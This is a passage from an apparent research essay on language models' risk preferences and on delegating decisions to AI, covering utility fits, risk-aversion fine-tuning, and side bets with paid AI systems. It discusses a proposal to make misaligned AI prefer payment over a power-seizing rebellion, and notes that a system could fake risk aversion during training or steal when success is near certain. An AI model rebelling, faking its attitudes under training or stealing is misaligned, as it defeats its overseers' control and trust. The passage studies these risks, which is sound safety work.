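which is the expected value of the quadratic utility x − βx². Every model was averse to risk, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

Quadratic utility belongs to the HARA class. Its risk tolerance is 1/(2β) − x, so its cautiousness is −1 and tolerance falls as returns rise. For the most risk-averse model, tolerance would fall from 44 at a return of zero to 24 at a return of 20 per cent. Partners who all had quadratic utilities could have a surrogate, but they would not be unanimous if their beliefs differed.

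But Buchanan and Foster assumed this shape, and their design could hardly have distinguished it from the exponential one. If an investor has exponential utility with risk tolerance *a*, a normally distributed return is worth μ − σ²/(2*a*) to them. The two formulas differ only by the term βμ², which is small for most of the portfolios offered. The main experiment also never varied the model's supposed wealth. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) instead fitted constant relative risk aversion, under which tolerance is proportional to wealth, to models' choices between lotteries. The models' choices were further from those of human participants when the prompts were in Chinese than in English. Neither study shows that any model has constant risk tolerance by default.

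The models' choices also depended on things that should not matter. When two portfolios were identical, several models almost always picked the same letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Still, the models nearly always preferred a higher return with less risk, and their rankings rarely contained cycles. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options before estimating β, but an ordinary user would see only one order, which could decide the choice between nearly equal options.

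Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can change the attitude. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and, in a separate run, 0.0045. On new portfolios they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, each target is more than three standard errors from the measured value. The differences are small for practical purposes, and the trained models treated identical portfolios almost equally.

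### Training exponential utility on purpose

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes training AI systems to have exponential utility for the resources they control. The purpose is safety rather than agreement between partners: if a system's goals differ from what its developers intended, it should still prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

The main example uses the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth of w dollars, which gives a risk tolerance of $100. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise. Unlimited wealth has a utility of 1, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. A promise of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x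 reaches $394. A system that cared only about expected resources would want nearly the whole universe in exchange for not rebelling.

Constant tolerance also helps a trainer, because the right choice between two gambles does not depend on what the system already owns or expects to receive. The trainer can reward that choice without knowing either.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil this attitude in four Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula for its utility. A copy of each model that could read a description then taught a copy that could not. They used open-ended situations for training and kept menus of gambles with stated probabilities for the test.

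The models became more risk-averse, Gemma much more than Qwen. In the Gemma models, this risk aversion also extended to computing time and, to a lesser extent, to money for a user and lives saved. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the test, their best Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained directly on menus of gambles. For Gemma, direct training worked at least as well as the other method.

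A correct choice on this test is weak evidence of exponential utility. In one item, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first has a 14 per cent chance of losing the $70,000 and an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000. The second has a 22 per cent chance of losing the $70,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. With a risk tolerance of $100, losing $70,000 is so bad that only its probability matters, so the first gamble is correct. A model that always picked the smaller chance of loss would choose it too. Gambles close to the point of indifference are a better test of the formula, and the trained version of the largest Gemma model was too cautious on all of them. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

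The proposal needs the attitude to hold at stakes far larger than any in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this by making Qwen3-8B risk-averse in small gambles and then offering it astronomically large ones. Dhoot and colleagues call the earlier evidence on such transfer partial. It comes from hypothetical gambles, which a capable system might recognise as hypothetical. A system that hides its goals could also pretend to be risk-averse during training.

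Thornley and MacAskill accept that a system confident enough of success would still rebel, and that one that is too risk-averse might steal $10 when it is almost certain to succeed, instead of working for a larger but less certain payment. They expect systems to follow the formula only loosely and think this would be enough for their purpose.

It may not be enough for unanimity about large ventures, on which the logarithmic partners disagreed despite their side bet.

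### Bets with a system that owns nothing

An agent can make a side bet only if it has something to win or lose. Thornley and MacAskill would pay AI systems real money to spend, subject to some vetting, and they count future payments as part of a system's wealth. A wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year.

With that much wealth, a machine could cover a useful side bet. Suppose Ben has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $100,000 and a belief of 0.4, and the machine has a risk tolerance of $100 and a belief of 0.8. Under the efficient contract, the machine receives a thousandth of the venture's payoff, plus a side bet that wins it about $69 if the venture succeeds and costs it about $110 if the venture fails. It then chooses as if the probability of success were 0.40, which is almost exactly the pooled belief. Ben pays very little for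 an agent that acts on his opinion, but he doesn't benefit from the machine's opinion, so the contract suits him only if he thinks the machine has no special knowledge.

The arrangement is sensitive to what the machine believes. If one run of the machine reasons its way to a probability of 0.7 while the bet still assumes 0.8, that run will act as if the probability were 0.28. If the machine is sure that Ben will collect its losses but thinks it has only a 51 per cent chance of receiving its winnings, it will act as if the probability were 0.50. Many copies of a model can also run at once, and a copy that cares nothing about payments to the others needs its own wage and its own bet. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend paying every copy.

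A small budget can change an agent's attitude to risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents*, study agents that must stop once their resources run out. The threat of being stopped can make an agent more or less willing to take risks than its principal, who may not face the same limit. A machine that had to shut down after losing its $394 might therefore not act as if its risk tolerance were constant.

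Developers already train systems with rewards, but a bonus that depends only on the state would not change the choices of a system that maximises expected reward. The bonus adds the same amount to the value of every act. Side bets affect the choices of partners with exponential utility only because extra money makes further money worth less to them.

A developer could instead rescale the rewards, as in the contract between the risk-neutral owner and manager. Suppose the system believes the probability of success is 0.8 and the developer wants it to choose as if it were 0.62. Multiplying its rewards by 0.775 in success and by 1.9 in failure would achieve this if its belief stayed the same. But training tends to change the belief as well. If half the ventures in training succeed and the system learns this, the rescaled rewards will make it act as if the probability were 0.29. The developer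 can give a reward that depends on the outcome only once the outcome is known, and the system can then learn from it. Rewards are therefore a poor substitute for bets on questions that nobody can settle during training, and those are the questions on which beliefs are likely to keep differing.

Reward in training also need not be something the system wants, keeps or can refuse. If the system has no stake of its own, it makes no sense to ask whether a contract is efficient for it, and the results on bargaining and unanimity do not apply to it as a member of the group. A developer can still use Ross's similarity condition to decide which choices to reward.

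### From familiar tasks to every task

Good results on familiar tasks support delegating similar tasks. If a system made no mistakes in 500 tasks drawn at random from some source, its error rate on tasks from that source is probably below 0.6 per cent. That figure does not apply to tasks from other sources, so the test does not establish total trust, which covers every quantity and every threshold.

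In Potash's test, half of DeepSeek V4-Pro's gaps were no larger than about 0.013, but it was consistently wrong on a few items. A principal who looked only at its typical answers would have no reason to worry. If other people can choose which decisions the system faces, they can look for these exceptions and present them repeatedly.

Smolin and Wilder found some evidence to the contrary. For the most capable models, patterns learned from two subject areas predicted decisions in the third with high accuracy. But all three areas involved a single decision about one yes-or-no fact. In experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, a small change of format had large effects. Models trained on menus of gambles often bet their whole budget when they were free to choose the amount.

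A principal may also be unable to influence some of a system's decisions at all. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, put 20 business dilemmas to versions of GPT, Claude and Llama and tested whether changing the circumstances changed the recommendation. Llama's recommendations were much harder to change after the training that developers use to instil values such as honesty and safety. Those of GPT and Claude were at least about as rigid, and rigidity varied with the kind of decision. A company that buys such a system can't alter that training. Where the recommendation is fixed, neither a new belief nor a side bet will change it. People may want recommendations about dangerous acts to be fixed, but the theorems then apply only to the choices that remain open.

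Herrmann and colleagues give two reasons for assuming expected utility even though neural networks may have preferences that are inconsistent or depend on context. First, the assumption provides a standard of rational delegation, which people can adjust for their own limits and circumstances. Second, it gives a lower bound on the difficulty of universal delegation. If universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment when both parties are rational and transparent, it should be no easier with an opaque system.

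The first reason seems right for the principal, who can use the theory to decide what to check. The second is plausible but not proven. The argument assumes that an agent who prefers one act to another keeps that preference when both acts become parts of larger conditional acts, but a system sensitive to framing may not.

The second reason also supports only the negative results. The positive result, that partners with exponential utility can agree on everything, doesn't guarantee that systems which only roughly fit the assumptions will agree. To rely on it, the partners would have to measure the machine's beliefs and risk tolerance on the kinds of venture they mean to delegate, at the stakes they expect, and in the runs that will make the decisions.
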